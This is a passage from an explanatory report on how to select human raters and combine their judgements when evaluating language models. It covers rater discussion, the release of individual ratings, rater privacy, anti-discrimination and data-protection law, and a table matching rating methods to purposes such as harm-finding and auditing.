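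The earlier example of a coded insult shows how discussion among raters could help. If 20% of the pool recognises the insult, a majority of five raters flags it only 6% of the time. If, whenever at least one of the five recognises it, an explanation persuades each of the others with a probability of one half, the panel flags it 52% of the time.

Mistakes can also spread this way. In the same example, a majority wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of harmless comments. That share rises to 16% if mistaken explanations are as persuasive as correct ones, and to about 2% if they persuade only one person in ten. The method therefore depends on good reasons being more convincing than bad ones. That seems plausible when a rater can point to documented uses of a phrase, and less so when one rater writes more confidently than the rest. These figures are illustrative, and a developer should test the method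 on comments with known meanings.

It also costs more. If five raters paid £9 an hour each spend five minutes on a text instead of one minute, rating that text costs £3.75 rather than 75p.

### What to record and release

Later users can combine ratings differently only if the developer keeps each person's ratings. Evaluations of language models still frequently combine labels by plurality vote, according to *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026). Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that combined labels agree disproportionately with White raters. Anyone who receives only the combined labels can't check for this.

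A 2022 framework, CrowdWorkSheets, lists questions for developers to answer about how they collected their ratings. The questions cover task design, the choice of raters, the platform and pay, the analysis of disagreement, and the release and upkeep of the data. Developers can record the answers with little effort during a project, but reconstructing them afterwards is hard.

Releasing individual ratings with demographic profiles creates a privacy risk, because many profiles fit only one rater. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could link such records to other data and learn private facts about a rater.

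Protecting raters can also distort the groups. To preserve anonymity, Homan and colleagues merged four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two people who didn't give their race and one who chose "Other". Members of this category of seven were an estimated 2.6 times as likely as White raters not to call a conversation safe, one of the study's clearest racial differences. But they had little in common beyond coming from categories with few raters. A developer could avoid creating such a group by publishing individual ratings under random identifiers without demographic profiles, and giving researchers access to the profiles only under an agreement.

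### What the law allows

OpenAI's researchers cited legal reasons for not hiring raters by demographic criteria, and US law shows why a developer might be cautious. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from refusing to hire people because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes an exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular religion, sex or national origin, but not a particular race. Title VII protects employees, whereas many raters are contractors. But section 1981 of Title 42 of the United States Code also covers contractors, because it gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. Britain's Equality Act 2010 is more flexible, since it lets an employer require a protected characteristic, including race, if the work needs it and the requirement is proportionate.

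Privacy law applies to records about raters. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. To use such data, a developer usually needs the rater's explicit consent or another ground listed in the article, such as certain kinds of research with safeguards. Age and gender are not on the list, but the regulation's general rules still apply to them, including the Article 5 rule against collecting more personal data than the purpose requires.

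These laws make it safer to open a job to everyone, select on relevant knowledge and collect group categories separately for checking. A test can still be discriminatory, though, and the rules for paid research participants may differ from those for workers. A developer who wants to reserve places by race needs legal advice for each country.

### Matching the method to the purpose

The best way to choose raters and combine their judgements depends on which mistake would be worst. A developer searching for harms should accept some false alarms to avoid missing a serious problem. An auditor needs enough people in each group to tell a real difference from chance. The table gives a suggested starting point for each of four common purposes.

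| Purpose | Choosing raters | Using group categories | Combining judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding harms | Test for relevant knowledge; recruit widely, including through community organisations | To decide where to advertise, not whom to hire | Keep every objection with its reason; have others review it |
| Auditing for unequal treatment | Recruit enough people in each group to compare, with extra recruitment for small groups | Essential; ask again for each audit and store the answers securely | Compare groups with a multilevel model; report the uncertainty and the overlap |
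| Training one general model | Sample at random where possible; use specialists for factual questions | To check and correct the mix of the pool | Keep individual ratings; look for items on which groups' majorities conflict before averaging |
| Writing rules | Select at random, with more places for the people most affected | To make sure that affected groups are present | Discuss, then vote; publish the reasons and the votes of those most affected |
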